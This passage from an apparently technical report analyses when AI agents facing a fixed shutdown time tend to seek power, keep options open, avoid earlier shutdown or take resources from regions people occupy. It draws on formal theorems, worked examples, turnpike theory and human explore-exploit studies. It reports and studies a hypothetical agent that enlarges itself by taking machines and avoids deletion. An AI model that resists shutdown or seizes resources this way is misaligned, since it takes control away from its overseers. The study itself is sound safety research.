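The results so far assume that the agent solves its problem exactly, which a real system with a deadline may not do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. They define a decision procedure as any function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of ending up in a given set of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if some reshuffling of the settings turns every setting under which A is more likely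 into one under which B is more likely. If k different reshufflings do this and never produce the same setting, then in every family of reshuffled settings at least k times as many favour B as favour A.

Many procedures pass. One that picks among outcomes at random passes whenever B is the larger set, and so does a simple learner that tries actions, estimates their rewards and then repeats the best one. A procedure that always picks A, whatever its setting, fails.

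Turner and Tadepalli's main example has a fixed stop. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores the rooms of a temple. The agent acts for 1,000 steps and is rewarded only for the screen at step 1,000. Turner and Tadepalli divide the screens it can reach by then into those that require leaving the first room and those that don't. Many more require leaving, because rooms, scores and inventories can appear in many combinations. Let k be the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. If the agent always brings about the best-rewarded final screen, then at least k times as many ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the screens make it leave as make it stay.

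The horizon affects this argument only by limiting what the agent can reach by the last step. Turner and Tadepalli don't vary the horizon, but if the agent has too few steps to get out of the first room, it can reach no screens outside, and the tendency to leave disappears. More time can add screens inside the room as well as outside, so the ratio may not rise with every added step.

Lack of skill has the same effect as lack of time. Deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider for it, which reward items carried at the end, so rearranging those rewards can't make it leave. For a learner that can explore three more rooms, they argue that if it stays because a key in the first room earns more than a sword outside, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. This step works best for a learner that settles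 for one item. A perfect optimiser would leave either way, because carrying both items earns more than carrying the key alone.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure approaches a power-seeking one the longer it runs, it will show the same tendency after some finite computing time. Their example is value iteration, which improves its estimates of optimal values in repeated sweeps. Starting from zero, n sweeps compute exactly the optimal values for an agent with n steps left. So if the conjecture holds for value iteration, a discounting agent far enough from a fixed stop will share the tendencies of one that never stops, which fits the bound of γⁿ above.

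### The unrolling objection

All of these results count reward functions over states, and adding the clock changed what a state is. In an online exchange with Turner, a critic of the theory gave an example in which changing the state makes instrumental convergence disappear. Take any environment and add to its state a log of every action the agent has taken, which affects nothing else. Two different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the map of states becomes a tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the tree branches evenly everywhere. With independent rewards, every state then has the same POWER, and no action is optimal for more goals than any other. The critic found it absurd that a log with no effect on the environment could change the result.

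Turner accepted the mathematical result that, for most goals over the logged states, no kind of action is generally useful. But the original goals didn't depend on the log. When they are carried over to the larger process, they give the same reward to any two states that differ only in the log. Under those goals, the agent avoids shutdown exactly as often as before. Turner also thought the log was unusual because it has to keep recording the agent's choices even when they no longer affect anything else. A security camera in the room stops recording those choices once the agent is destroyed.

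If the run never ends, a modeller can answer the objection by leaving the log out of the state. This is harder with a fixed stop, because the best action depends on the time, so the state has to include a clock. A clock holds less information than a full log, and two paths that reach the same place at the same time still lead to the same state. But it also lets the same place have a different reward at each time step, which alone can change the count a great deal.

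In an example worked out for this report, an agent chooses between two doors and then has ten rewarded steps, pressing one of two buttons at each step. Behind the left door, the buttons do nothing and the agent stays in one position. Behind the right door, the buttons let it choose between two positions. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The table shows how many goals favour the right door.

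| What the goal can depend on | Goals favouring the right door |
|---|---|
| Position only | 67% |
| Position and time | 92% |
| The whole sequence of positions | 99.9% |
| Every button pressed | 50% |

The doors are the same in every row, and only the kind of goal changes. When rewards depend on position and time, the agent on the right receives the higher of two new random rewards at every step, and this advantage adds up over ten steps. When the goal ranks whole sequences, the right door offers 1,024 sequences and the left door offers one. When the goal can depend on every button press, both doors offer 1,024 sequences. Turner has drawn the same contrast elsewhere between goals over what an agent observes, which strongly favour keeping control, and goals over what it does, which favour no particular behaviour.

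Turner's reply also works for the clock, and it seems right. The prime-finder values a prime found at noon as much as one found at midnight. If the modeller adds the time to the state but keeps the rewards tied across hours, the share goes back to 67 percent. Any reshuffling must then move a position's rewards at all hours together, so that they stay tied. Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows this, because it lets the modeller restrict the settings in advance and count only reshufflings that stay within the restriction.

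That leaves the choice of restriction to the modeller. The critic proposed weighting goals by simplicity, because a real system is more likely to have a goal with a short description. Turner doubted that this would settle the choice, since some simple goals refer to past actions. Simple goals can also depend on the time, such as delivering something by Friday.

### How much the counts predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, avoids part of this difficulty by using finite decision trees, in which every path ends. His agents care only about the final outcome. Many branches can end in the same outcome, so recording the path changes nothing unless each path is also counted as a different outcome. The agents do not discount. Their utilities are random, but Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and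 an agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

Tarsney defines power as the range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about from a given position. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The result is weaker when one range contains only a relabelled copy of the other. In one of his examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more power in the relabelled sense, but a random agent is equally likely to go either way, because it goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1.

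At the agent's last decision before a fixed stop, none of these rankings can favour one action over another, because each action leads to a single lottery and one single-member set can't strictly contain another. This holds whatever the goals are. It follows from Tarsney's definitions, though he doesn't draw the conclusion himself. It also matches the last step in the fork example, where one cell lay in each direction.

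Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict a random agent's choices, even with many steps left. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. A theory that doesn't specify the agent's goal therefore can't determine which position is worth more.

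Tarsney expects the theorems to predict more about agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power is attractive under almost any goal. A fixed stop removes this option for an agent that would need ten years to get such power but has only ten days. An agent that could get it in ten days still has the option, so the stop is little reassurance in that case.

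Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and one of his objections concerns the choice of end states. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner's model with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all its states as much the same, in which case counting them separately was a mistake and counting the alternatives to shutdown separately may be one too.

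A fixed stop makes this problem harder to avoid, because the modeller must decide whether to record the end as one state or as thousands, and the result depends on that decision. The best defence is that an agent's goal might plausibly depend on the differences between Pac-Man's final configurations, but not on the number of sheep. That seems reasonable, but it assumes something about what agents want, which the counting was meant to avoid.

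Thorstad also argues that reshuffled goals reveal little about an actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. Most reshufflings of his values over the many things he could do to her would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal. Similarly, the 92 percent and 33 percent in the fork example aren't probabilities that a trained system will go right, because training doesn't pick goals independently at random.

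He also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the worry is that AI systems will take power from people. This objection is stronger when the stop can't be moved, because the agent can then avoid only an earlier shutdown, not the final one. The claim that matters most is then that agents will gather resources in ways that leave others with less. Turner and colleagues conjecture this for γ close to 1 but do not prove it.

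Most of these objections don't apply to the prime-finder's calculation. It uses one known reward and works backwards from the deletion, so it requires no assumptions about which goals are common or how many end states there are, though its conclusion still depends on the accuracy of the figures used.

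## Does the value of keeping options open fall as the stop approaches?

The prime-finding program seeks more machines for a specific use, whereas an agent that keeps its options open may never use most of those options. The value of keeping them open usually falls as the stop approaches. Whether it falls gradually or all at once depends largely on whether the agent collects reward at every step or only for the state it is in at the end.

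### A dead end and a hub

Suppose an agent has n rewarded steps left, doesn't discount, and has two moves available. It can enter a dead end and stay there until the stop, or it can enter a hub, from which it must move at the next step to one of two states that it can't leave. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it moves. This example and the other fixed-stop calculations below are this reference's own.

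With running reward, the dead end pays n times its reward, which averages n/2. The hub pays once, averaging 1/2, and the better of the two permanent states then pays for the remaining n−1 steps, averaging 2/3 each time. The hub's average advantage is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac23(n-1)-\frac n2=\frac{n-1}{6}.$$

The advantage comes entirely from the hub's second exit. With only one exit, the route through the hub would also average 1/2 per step. The advantage shrinks by 1/6 with each step that passes, because the agent has one step fewer to spend in the better state.

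As under discounting, the share of goals that favour the hub equals the average worth of the hub route per step:

$$\frac{1}{2n}+\frac23\left(1-\frac1n\right)=\frac23-\frac{1}{6n}.$$

Turner and colleagues give the share for the same map with discounting as (3+γ)/6. Setting γ = 1 − 1/n turns their formula into this one, because the hub's reward then has weight 1/n in both.

| Steps left | Goals favouring the hub | Average advantage of the hub | Goals favouring the hub if entry costs 0.5 |
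|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 58.3% | 0.17 | 33.6% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 0.67 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 65.0% | 1.50 | 60.0% |

Between ten steps left and two, the share of goals for which the hub is better falls by less than seven percentage points, while the hub's average advantage falls by almost 90%. The share changes less because it records only which route is better, and for most goals that doesn't change until the last step. For example, suppose an agent's reward per step is 0.5 in the dead end and the hub, 0.8 in one permanent state and 0.3 in the other. The agent prefers the hub both with ten steps left and with two, so it counts equally towards the share each time, but its gain from choosing the hub falls from 2.7 to 0.3.

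The last column shows why the size of the gain matters. If entering the hub carries a penalty of half a unit of reward, about what an average state gives in one step, the hub is still the better choice for most goals with ten steps left, but for only a third of goals with two steps left. Theorems that count goals can therefore understate the importance of a near stop. They count a slight preference for open options the same as a strong one, even though a small penalty would outweigh the slight one.

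### When only the final state counts

Suppose the agent's reward depends only on where it is at the stop, as in the Montezuma's Revenge example. With two or more steps left, an agent that enters the hub can finish in the better of the two permanent states, which averages 2/3, while the dead end averages 1/2. The hub's advantage is therefore 1/6 whether two steps remain or a thousand. With one step left, the agent would finish in the hub itself, which also averages 1/2, so the advantage is zero. The share of goals for which the hub is the better choice is two thirds with two or more steps left and one half with one.

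Running reward gives the agent reward for each step it spends in a good state, so every lost step reduces the option's value. Final-state reward is given once, however long the agent has been in that state. The agent therefore needs only enough time to arrive, and a thousand steps are no better than two. If it could wait at the start without losing access to the hub, it would have no reason to enter the hub before the second-to-last step.

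Suppose an agent collects running reward and also receives a bonus at the stop equal to ten times the final state's reward. The hub's average advantage is then about 3.2 with ten steps left, about 1.8 with two, and zero with one.

The sudden drop also depends on the map, since both permanent states become unreachable at the same moment. The decline is gradual if the hub is replaced with a long corridor in which the agent moves one cell per step and can stop for good in any cell. With n steps left, it can finish in any of n cells, so the best of them averages n/(n+1). The corridor's advantage over the dead end is 0.41 with ten steps left, 0.33 with five, 0.17 with two and zero with one. Going from ten steps to nine reduces the advantage by less than 0.01, whereas going from two to one reduces it by 0.17. Each lost step removes one possible ending, which matters less when many others remain.

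### Two choices now or three choices later

In the hub example, one route offers a choice and the other doesn't. More often, both offer choices, and some of them take longer to reach. Under discounting, three permanent choices after one forced waiting step had more POWER than two immediate ones only when γ was above 2/3. With a fixed stop and running reward, two immediate choices are worth 2n/3 on average. The delayed three are worth 1/2 for the waiting step and 3/4 for each of the other n−1 steps. The delayed set is ahead when

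$$\frac12+\frac34(n-1)>\frac23 n,\qquad\text{that is, when } n>3.$$

The two sets are equal at exactly three steps, which matches the earlier threshold, since 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

| Steps left | Average value, two choices now | Average value, three choices after a step | Goals favouring the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 42.1% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 49.9% |
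| 5 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 51.7% |
| 10 | 6.67 | 7.25 | 55.7% |

With four steps left, the delayed set is worth more on average, but the immediate set is still better for slightly more than half of all goals. The immediate set offers two choices, and the better of two draws has a median of 0.71 but a mean of 0.67, because an occasional poor pair pulls the mean down. The immediate set therefore wins more often than its average value would suggest. Waiting is better for a majority of goals only when at least five steps are left.

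If only the final state counts, the waiting step doesn't reduce the agent's reward as long as the agent gets past it before the stop. The delayed set therefore has a higher value than the other set (3/4 versus 2/3) when two or more steps remain, but a lower value (1/2 versus 2/3) when only one step remains.

As the stop approaches, an agent with running reward still values options but comes to prefer those it can use soon. Turner and colleagues suggest that impatient policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER and very patient ones long-term POWER. A fixed stop can shift a single agent from long-term to short-term POWER during a run. Even at the last step, having two places to go instead of one is worth 1/6 on average, but the agent can no longer preserve options because it has no further choices to make.

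### Longer waits

The match between γ and 1 − 1/n is exact only for a wait of one step. Under discounting, the POWER an agent will have after d forced steps has a weight of γᵈ. With a fixed stop, the agent can't control d of the n remaining rewards, so the weight is 1 − d/n, which reaches zero when the wait is as long as the time left. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of ten steps, so it is natural to compare it with an agent that has exactly ten steps left.

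| Length of the wait | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight with ten steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 5 steps | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 9 steps | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0 |

The weights at γ = 0.9 fall more slowly because a random stop can come later than expected, leaving the agent time to use what it waited for.

For an agent with a fixed stop, the weight of a given wait also falls as the run goes on. A five-step wait has a weight of 0.9 with fifty steps left, 0.5 with ten left and zero with five left.

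Under the formula 1 − d/n, a wait of d steps that leads to three choices beats two immediate choices on average only if the agent has more than 3d steps left. With five choices it needs more than 2d, and however many choices there are, it needs more than 1.5d. So a ten-step wait can't beat two immediate choices on average when fifteen or fewer steps are left. A discounting agent with an effective horizon of only about ten could accept the same wait if it led to enough choices. Anyone who models a fixed stop with a γ that has the same effective horizon will therefore overestimate the appeal of options that take a long time to reach.

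### Finding out what the options are worth

So far the agent has known the reward in every state. If it has to learn the rewards by trying options, an untried option may be worth keeping open even when it looks worse than the alternative. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) illustrates this with restaurants. Someone who is leaving town tomorrow will probably go to a restaurant they already love, but someone who is staying for a while has more reason to try a new one, because they can go back if it turns out to be better.

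A small calculation shows how much the number of remaining visits matters. Let the familiar restaurant be worth s per visit. The new one is worth some fixed amount, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which a single visit reveals. With n visits left, the first visit to the new restaurant is worth 1/2 on average, and on each of the others the diner can choose the better restaurant, which averages (1+s²)/2. Always going to the familiar restaurant is worth ns. Comparing the two totals, trying the new restaurant is worthwhile when

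$$s<\frac{\sqrt n}{1+\sqrt n}.$$

With one visit left, the new restaurant is worth trying only if the familiar one is worth less than the average of 0.5. That threshold rises to 0.59 with two visits left, 0.71 with six, 0.83 with 25 and 0.91 with 100. So a diner whose familiar restaurant is worth 0.7 should try the new one with six visits left but not with five.

If only the last visit counted, the value of information would again drop suddenly. The diner could try the new restaurant on any earlier visit without losing anything, and the information would be worth (1−s)²/2, or 0.045 when s is 0.7, whether two visits or a hundred were left. On the last visit it would be worth zero, because there would be no later choice for it to affect.

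The limit in the restaurant example is a simple case of a finite-horizon Gittins index, which scores an uncertain option by the guaranteed reward that would be equally attractive. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016), the index depends on the agent's current beliefs about the option and on the time remaining, so two agents with identical beliefs can choose differently because one has fewer rounds left. For rewards that follow a bell curve, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reduces those beliefs to two numbers, the expected reward and how uncertain it is.

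### What people do with one choice left and with six

People show the same sensitivity to the number of choices left, at least on average. The main evidence comes from an experiment in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014). *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration* (Geana, 2015) describes the experiment in full. Thirty-one Princeton students each played 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine gave between 1 and 100 points around a fixed average, and the two averages differed by 4 to 30 points. The students knew that one machine was always better on average, but not which.

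In ordinary games of this kind, people play the better machine more often and so learn more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they are seeking points or information. The experiment avoided this problem by dictating the first four plays. In half of the information conditions, students had to play one machine once and the other three times. In the other half, they played each machine twice. They then had either one free choice or six, and could tell which from the length of the machines on the screen. The analysis used only the first free choice, when short and long games differed only in the number of choices left.

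With six choices left, students were more attracted to the machine they knew less about. They chose it half the time even when its observed average was 8 points lower. Geana measured this attraction as an "information bonus", the number of points by which a student seemed to overvalue that machine. The bonus was higher in these long games for 25 of the 30 people analysed, a difference far too large to put down to chance (t(29) = 5.05).

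The students' choices also became less predictable in the long games. This "decision noise" increased for 28 of the 30. An optimal player would have no decision noise, since it would calculate exactly what each machine's information was worth. Like the students, it would have a higher information bonus in long games than in short ones, but the students' bonus was larger than optimal.

Geana found a similar effect in a second experiment with wheels of fortune. One of the two wheels had four hidden prizes, and spinning it could reveal them. On the first spin of a game, people chose that wheel 38 percent of the time when they had one spin and 56 percent when they had five. When neither wheel had hidden prizes, the number of spins made no difference. This suggests that people with more spins left were looking for information they could use, rather than simply being careless because they had more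 chances.

Wang and Wilson repeated the slot-machine experiment with 65 people and found both effects again. People chose the lesser-known machine more often with six choices left than with one (t(64) = 6.92). When they knew both machines equally well, they also chose the one with the lower observed average more often with six choices left (t(64) = 7.99). Wang and Wilson presented each starting situation twice, without telling the players, to check whether apparently random choices were repeated. They estimate that at least 14 percent of the variability is a consistent response to what the player has seen.

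An independent test supports the effect on information-seeking more strongly than the effect on noise. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave the slot-machine task to 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. In both sessions, people sought more information when they had six choices left, with estimated effects of 0.81 and 1.18. They were also more willing to go against the higher expected reward in the first session (0.74), but this effect was close to zero in the second (−0.07).

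The task was poor at identifying which individuals adjust most to the time left. The information-seeking measure scored 0.300 between sessions and the other measure 0.105, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same position relative to each other. Witte and colleagues attribute part of this inconsistency to difference scores, which subtract behaviour in short games from behaviour in long ones and so combine the errors of both.

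People did not always seek information even when they had time to use it. In another of Witte and colleagues' tasks, which ran for 200 rounds, people avoided the options they were uncertain about. The average payments of the four options kept drifting, so what people learned went out of date, and having many choices left did not guarantee that the information would stay useful for long.

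## How long before the stop does gathering resources cease to pay?

The prime-finding program can enlarge itself only once, by taking over two machines. But many resources can be used to get more of the same resource, as when a firm spends its profits on equipment that earns further profits. An agent with such a resource has to decide how long to keep building it up before using it for its goal.

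### Reinvest first, consume last

In a model worked out for this report, an agent starts with one unit of capital, and each unit yields 0.25 units of output per step. The agent can consume output as its reward or turn it into new capital, which starts to yield at the next step. Capital never wears out, but the agent can't consume it, and it is worth nothing after the stop. The agent doesn't discount future rewards.

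Take one unit of output at a moment when j steps remain after the current one. If the agent consumes it now, it is worth 1. If the agent reinvests it, the new capital yields 0.25 at each of the j later steps, or 0.25j in all. Reinvesting is therefore better when

$$0.25\,j>1,\qquad\text{that is, when } j>\frac{1}{0.25}=4.$$

The payback time is four steps, which is how long the new capital takes to yield as much as the agent put into it. If exactly four steps remain after the investment, the two choices are equally good. The option to reinvest the yield doesn't change this threshold, because reinvestment happens later and is also worthwhile only if more than four steps remain after it.

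The best plan is to reinvest everything until about five steps are left and then consume everything. Over n steps, where n is at least 4, this gives a total of 1.25ⁿ⁻⁴.

| Steps in the run | Total from consuming throughout | Total from the best plan | Steps spent reinvesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 3.81 | 5 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 35.5 | 15 |
| 40 | 10.00 | 3,081 | 35 |

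(In runs of six or more steps, reinvesting for one more step gives the same total.) A longer run lengthens only the building phase. Building first multiplies the agent's reward by seven in a 20-step run, adds 4 percent in a six-step run, and adds nothing in a four-step run.

Without a stop, no plan in the model is best, because the agent can always do better by waiting one more step before it starts consuming, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The same is true of a discounting agent with γ above 0.8, because capital then grows faster than the discount factor shrinks its value.

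The threshold also depends on capital being worthless at the stop. If the agent could consume its capital one for one in the final step, reinvesting would always be worthwhile, and 20 steps would give about 87 units. If it could recover half of each unit, new capital would have to produce only the other half to break even, and the time needed would fall to two steps.

### What diminishing returns change

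The switch from building to consuming is abrupt because the model is linear. Whether a unit of output is better used for building or consuming doesn't depend on how much the agent already owns or has consumed, so the agent puts all its output into one or the other.

Returns can diminish in two ways, with different effects. One is that new capital may yield less the more capital the agent already has. Suppose K units of capital yield 0.5√K per step in total, so that the first extra unit still adds about 0.25 per step. The payback time is then 4√K steps, which is four steps with one unit of capital, eight with four units and twelve with nine. An agent with a 20-step run now reinvests for only eight steps and consumes for twelve, which gives it 17.2 units, compared with 10 from consuming throughout. It still switches abruptly, but much earlier, because the capital it has accumulated lengthens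 the payback time.

Alternatively, extra consumption within a step may be worth less and less to the agent. Suppose capital again yields a constant 0.25, but the reward for a step is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With n steps left, where n is at least 5, the agent should consume 5/n of its output and reinvest the rest. It reinvests 75 percent with 20 steps left, 50 percent with ten, 17 percent with six and nothing with five or fewer. The incentive to gather fades gradually, but it reaches zero at about the same point as in the linear model.

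### Turnpike theory

Economists found this pattern when they asked how a country should accumulate capital over a long plan. An economy has many kinds of capital, and in John von Neumann's growth model, one mix of them can grow fastest. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow noticed that a planner with a long enough horizon should move to that mix first, even if the plan has to end with a different one. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, quote the passage that named the idea after the American toll motorway: "It is exactly like a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads." On a long trip, a driver will go a few miles out of the way at either end to use the turnpike, but on a short trip the detour may not be worthwhile.

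In another example worked out for this report, a trader owns silver and wants to finish with as much silver as possible. Silver lent out grows by 10 percent per step and copper by 25 percent, but each exchange of one metal for the other loses 30 percent. Switching to copper and back therefore leaves 49 percent of the starting stock before growth. With five steps, switching returns 1.50 times the original stock, and staying in silver returns 1.61 times. With six steps, switching is slightly better, and with 20 it returns 42.5 times the original stock, compared with 6.7 for staying in silver. In a long run, the trader holds copper until the end and then exchanges it for silver, even though its goal doesn't include copper.

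From the 1960s on, Lionel McKenzie and other economists turned the image into theorems. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) gives the classical version for a plan with a fixed start and end, called the middle turnpike theorem. For any margin of error, there is a number T₀ such that in every plan of at least 2T₀ steps, the best path stays within that margin of the ideal level from step T₀ until T₀ steps before the end. The early turnpike theorem covers an agent that starts near the ideal level and can stay there from the first step. T₀ does not depend on the plan's length, so doubling a long plan roughly doubles the time on the turnpike without lengthening the departure near the end.

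Trélat and Zuazua prove a sharper result for systems that respond linearly to control and have costs that grow with the square of the distance from a target. If T is the length of the plan, the distance from the turnpike at time t is at most a constant times

$$e^{-\nu t}+e^{-\nu(T-t)}.$$

The first term is the influence of the start, and the second is the influence of the end. The number ν depends on the system and its costs, but not on T or on where the plan begins and ends. If ν is 0.5 per step, for example, the influence of the end halves with every 1.4 steps between the agent and the end. The theorem applies only if the agent can steer the system from any state to any other, and for nonlinear systems Trélat and Zuazua prove only a local version.

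Turnpike theory therefore predicts a kind of instrumental convergence without counting reward functions. If tin had the same growth rate and exchange costs as silver, a trader that wanted tin would also hold copper for most of a long run. Someone watching the two traders could not tell their goals apart until near the end. But the traders behave alike only because they share a turnpike, and the theorems don't show that agents with very different goals in a complicated world would share one.

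### When the stop no longer affects the first action

To decide what to do now, an agent needs only the first action of its plan. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that when a discounting agent has enough steps left, its best first action would also be best with no stop. The theorem applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover the capital model, where capital can grow without limit.

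Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof. In the endless problem, take the smallest gap in value between a best action and one that is not best, over all states. As the number of steps left increases, the finite-run values approach the endless ones. Once every finite-run value differs from its endless-run value by less than half that gap, an action that isn't best in the endless run can't be best in the finite one. The turnpike integer is the smallest number of steps beyond which this always holds.

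The number of steps therefore depends on how close the runner-up is to the best first action and how fast the finite-run values settle. By the earlier bound for rewards between 0 and 1, a stop n steps away lowers an action's value by at most γⁿ/(1−γ), so it cannot change the best first action once this bound is smaller than the gap in value between the top two. With a gap of 0.1, the bound falls below the gap at 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and at 688 for γ = 0.99.

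These are upper limits, and the true number can be far lower. The table, calculated for this report, uses the earlier choice between A, which gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and B, which gives nothing at the first step and 1 at every step after that. It shows how many steps an agent must have left for B to be better in a finite run.

| Discount factor | Steps left needed for B |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11 |
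| 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.91 | 25 |
| 0.901 | 45 |
| 0.9 | B is never better |

At γ = 0.99, the general limit is 240 steps, but 11 are enough for gathering to pay. A stop removes later rewards on both routes, so most of the loss cancels out when the two are compared. This fits the argument in *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* that how fast finite-run policies settle depends on differences in value between states, not only on the discount factor.

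The number in the table grows as γ falls toward 0.9, where the two options tie, so in this range less patient agents take longer to settle, contrary to intuition. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that in all but exceptional processes, the turnpike integer is finite at each discount factor but increases without limit near certain values. Near those values, a small error in γ could cause a large error in estimating how far away a stop has to be before it no longer matters. When two actions tie exactly in the endless problem, Shapiro's theorem doesn't determine which of them is best in a finite run.

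If the agent doesn't discount, there may be no such number. Suppose it must choose between two loops. The first pays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the second pays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, plus a single bonus of 0.1. With an even number of steps left, both loops give the same number of 1s and the bonus makes the second better. With an odd number, the first gives an additional 1. The best choice with 1,000 steps left is thus different from the best choice with 1,001, and it never settles. At γ = 0.99, by contrast, the first loop is always better from 23 steps up. (This example too was worked out for this report.)

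Piunovskiy gives a less obvious example, in which the agent is limited by a stock of units that it uses up, not by time. One action uses two units and earns a reward of 2. The other earns slightly more but occasionally uses three units, so its average reward per unit is lower. The first action is best whenever the stock is even, but the second is best whenever it is odd, however large, because one unit would otherwise be left over and the agent can risk using it.

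He also gives a condition that rules such cases out. If one more step becomes worth the same amount in every state as the run gets longer, an agent that doesn't discount must choose actions with the best long-run average when it is far from the stop. The condition holds, for instance, if after some fixed number of steps the agent has some chance of being in one particular state, the same one wherever it starts and whatever it does. The maps used to study power-seeking usually fail the condition because they contain permanent choices. An agent that has settled in A gains 0.9 from an additional step, and one that has taken B gains 1. Such a map can still have a threshold (for A and B without discounting it is again 11 steps), but one has to find it case by case.

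If the agent knows only the probability of stopping at each time, the average time left does not determine how much it should gather. Iida and Mori (1996), in *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon*, computed the best first order for a shop that stocks a product of uncertain lifetime. With an average lifetime of three periods, the best order fell from 8 items to 5 as they made the lifetime more variable, because a more variable lifetime with the same average is more likely to end early.

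### A model of taking resources

The models so far leave out whom the resources come from. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to test whether a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world it doesn't care about, such as the part where people live.

They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions, assigning each resource to at most one region, and then acts in all regions at once. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the region's state and returns some set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set it used. Unassigned resources carry over to the next step. The agent's utility is a sum over regions and depends only on their final states.

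The first two theorems concern a region the agent is indifferent to. A "cheap lunch" there is a course of action that produces new resources and gives back whatever it used. The first theorem is that if some best strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch, then at least one best strategy takes new resources from the region. The second is that if those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every best strategy takes something from the region. The third extends this to an agent that cares about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

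The second theorem requires the region to deliver each resource by the step at which the agent needs it, so a resource with a long lead time doesn't qualify if the run is short. The agent must also be able to achieve the better result elsewhere before the stop. Other features make time matter less than it usually would. The agent acts everywhere at once, so gathering never takes time away from its goal, whereas it does for the prime-finder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate cheap lunches with solar panels, which use energy first and return it later, but their definition requires every step to give back what it used. Read strictly, that excludes the panels and any other investment that takes time to return what it used.

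The Bit Universe example assumes that the agent can keep acting for as long as it likes. Each region is a row of bits. At every step, the agent can burn one bit per region, which ruins the bit and yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to flip one bit per region. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If those regions start with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about. The proof works by adding steps to a strategy that leaves two bits unburned, so that the agent burns one of them and uses the energy to flip a 0 elsewhere. A fixed stop may leave no time for those extra steps.

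To show how much this matters, we worked out a version with a stop for this report. The agent cares about one region of 100 zeros and is indifferent to another of 100 bits. It starts with no energy, and the energy from burning a bit becomes available at the next step.

| Steps left | Most 1s without touching the other region | Most 1s in all | Bits it must burn in the other region |
|---|---|---|---|
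| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 51 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 76 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 101 or more | 50 | 100 | 100 |

With up to 51 steps left, the agent runs out of time before it runs out of fuel, and it can burn some of its own zeros at no loss. It is then indifferent to taking bits from the other region and may still do so, but even a slight preference for leaving that region intact would prevent it. With 101 steps left, such a preference would have to outweigh fifty 1s to prevent it.

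Tarsney objects that a result built on such specific rules about regions and resources gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. The objection is fair. In the table, for example, the theorem's conclusion holds at 76 steps but fails at 51, with nothing else changed.

### Time left against payback time

The number of steps left says little about gathering until one compares it with how long a particular resource takes to repay its cost. Suppose acquiring a resource costs c units of reward, has a lead time of L steps and then adds y units per step. With running reward and no discounting, it pays if the agent has more than

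$$L+\frac{c}{y}$$

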